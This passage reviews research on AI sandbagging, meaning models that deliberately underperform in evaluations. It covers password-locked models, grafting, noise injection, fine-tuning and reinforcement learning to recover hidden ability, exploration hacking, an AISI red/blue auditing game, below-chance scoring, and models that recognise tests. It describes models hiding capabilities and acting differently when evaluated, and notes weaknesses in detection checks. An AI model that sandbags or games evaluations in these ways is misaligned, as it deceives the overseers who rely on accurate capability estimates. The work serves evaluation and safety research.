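On three locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. On programming, it recovered 92% to 105% for three coding models but only 39% for a general model, whose accuracy with the password also fell by 22 points. Steering can therefore work, though less reliably than the main table suggests.

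Grafting also used information that a real evaluator would lack, because the examples of full performance in the main experiment came from runs with the password. When Le and colleagues built the reference without the password, recovery on questions about hazardous knowledge was only about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but not the password, so the two methods are not equally useful to an auditor, even though their results were similar.

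The reference can come from a harmless subject, since a few runs with the password on school science questions were enough to recover about 90% of the hidden hazardous knowledge. However, it must come from the same kind of underperformance. A direction found by telling a model to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing when fine-tuning had created the lock.

Noise injection adds small random numbers to a model's weights, which usually lowers an ordinary model's score. But if whatever suppresses an ability is more fragile than the ability itself, a little noise can raise the score. The UK's AISI tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In models that had only been told to underperform, the best accuracy with noise was typically about twice the accuracy without it. In two locked models, the ratio was 1.09 on tasks they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks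 they performed well. Even a model that isn't sandbagging will often have a ratio slightly above 1, because the measure takes the best of many noisy scores.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, got a very different result for fine-tuning. They used two of the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*:

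| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 16% | 16% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% |
| Their own method | 52% | 52% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |

Their own method looks for the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to those heads.

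Fine-tuning may have worked poorly because its examples came from MMLU, while the lock covered hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice examples unlock models slowly and that examples from outside the locked subject help little. An evaluator who relied on this fine-tuning would have concluded that the models lacked knowledge that five examples in a prompt could bring out. One failed attempt at fine-tuning therefore doesn't establish the limit of a model's ability.

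### Underperformance that is harder to undo

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers add in a short final stage of training, so it may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that they trained to be locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked at the end of training, but the number was still small.

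Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt described an evaluation. One scored 85% normally and 4% when it saw such a description. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. But when they trained a model to underperform in freely written answers instead of single letters, grafting failed in three of four training runs.

Le and colleagues also added circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden requests, to a password-locked model. Grafting then lowered the score slightly, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they read only the probabilities of the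 answer letters, but it recovered 35% when the model had to write coherent text.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning can recover an ability that a model consistently avoids using. Such a model gives the training few good answers to reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write faulty code whenever a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of tests without the sign and 20% with it.

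Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a version weakly trained to underperform but barely changed the score of a strongly trained one. In a similar experiment with biology questions, the model became more accurate when there was no sign of an evaluation and less accurate when there was, even though the training rewarded accuracy in both cases. Models that had only been told to underperform on coding tasks mostly recovered within 150 training steps.

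Fine-tuning on good solutions worked much better. About 100 training steps on solutions from a smaller Qwen model restored the strongly trained coding model to its full performance. The smaller model was good enough because Jang and colleagues kept only its best solutions. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that training makes sandbagging significantly harder. These results support this claim when the evaluator has good answers for the model to copy, but much less when the model has to find them itself.

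Jang and colleagues count an ability as latent if a similar prompt or a small change to the model's weights would make good answers common. This definition covers cases where no prompt works. They don't say how small the change must be, and a large enough change could teach a model almost anything, so it matters that so few examples were often enough.

### Telling a sandbagger from a weak model

Detecting whether a model is hiding an ability is a different task from recovering that ability. Taylor and colleagues tested detection with two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. In the next phase, it had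 another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it did | Blue team's confidence that it sandbagged, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. In the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team may have overstated its confidence, because under the rules it could win only by assigning every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

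Expectations can mislead an auditor. The model Yew was a copy of a small public model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team had the small model for comparison, but still expected more of Yew and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, and such imitation may leave no visible sign in the answers. Jang and colleagues had more success with a language model that read only the final answers, which reliably distinguished their underperforming models from honest but weaker ones. The difference suggests that results on one kind of sandbagger may not apply to another. A probe trained to recognise deception flagged Cedar, but it also gave false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

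Fine-tuning Cedar on one solved example raised its scores on many tasks, which exposed it as hiding its ability. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking puzzles or train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on the puzzles by about 35 points, which would probably have convinced the team that Oak was hiding its ability.

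But the password raised Oak's score on those puzzles by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training had another cause. Honest models also improved; Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions after seeing one example. In noughts and crosses, many models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by copying the example.

A rise after training therefore doesn't show that a model was hiding ability, or how much. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Their exercise was small, with one blue team and two sandbaggers built from the same Llama model, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

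Detection rates matter because sandbaggers may be rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 models sandbag, and an audit flags half of the sandbaggers and a fifth of the honest models. It will flag 23 models, 18 of them honest. It will clear the other 77, including 5 sandbaggers, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 6.5%.

### Scores below chance

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to check whether a patient is faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score close to chance, so anyone who scores far lower must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and ten or fewer only about once in 7,300 tests. The evaluator should shuffle the options, since a model that always chose A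 would score badly if A was seldom correct.

This test would catch Le and colleagues' model that scored 4%, because a score well below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. It misses many other cases, since an ordinary low score is little evidence either way. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for such patterns directly but warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could defeat the check.

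### Models that recognise a test

A model has to distinguish tests from ordinary use if it is to underperform only when it matters. Taylor and colleagues cite work showing that leading models can already recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them. This can make capability estimates too low even if the model has no deliberate strategy. It can also make reliability estimates too high if the model works more carefully during a test than with a customer.

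*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made models more aware that they were being tested and found that they underperformed more. It suggests that tests with structured answers, such as code, may be more dependable than multiple-choice tests. This probably applies best to models that underperform in response to a prompt, because Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on code.

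An evaluator can look for sandbagging by giving a model the same questions with and without signs of a test. *Propensities Please* (2026) puts a note before each question that presents it as part of a fictional test for dangerous abilities. If a model scored 80% on the plain questions and 55% with the note, and the difference was too large for chance, the evaluator would know that the model could score at least 25 points higher than it did on the apparent test, even without knowing its full ability. The comparison fails if the model treats the plain questions as a test too. According to *Propensities Please*, the method shows a tendency to sandbag, not that a model is sandbagging on any particular evaluation.

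Jang and colleagues looked for a similar tendency in leading models that nobody had trained to underperform. They varied how much the models knew about their training, from only the fact that they were in training to a full explanation with a strategy for underperforming. Some models did reason about holding back when they had enough information, and they did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when it was in the prompt. *Exploration Hacking*, the researchers' summary on the Alignment Forum, adds that the models did not tend to do this spontaneously.

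Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models underperformed without being explicitly told to. Sandbagging therefore doesn't always require training or a direct order, although researchers had designed the controlled setting to study scheming. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 also sometimes underperformed in Anthropic's tests, but this is weak evidence of sandbagging because leftover safety training could explain it.

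None of these results shows a released model hiding a dangerous ability in a developer's ordinary tests. They don't rule it out either, since the AISI exercise suggests that auditors could miss it. The audit by Jang and colleagues also dates from April 2026, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune a model on correct examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging. In a risk assessment, it matters less whether the higher score comes from hidden ability or quick learning, because someone who stole the model could do the same training. But for a task such as designing a new weapon, there may be no correct examples to train on. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which requires a reliable way to judge the model's attempts and a model that sometimes makes good ones. On the tasks where a mistaken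 claim of inability would do the most harm, evaluators may therefore have to rely on indirect evidence that the model was trying.
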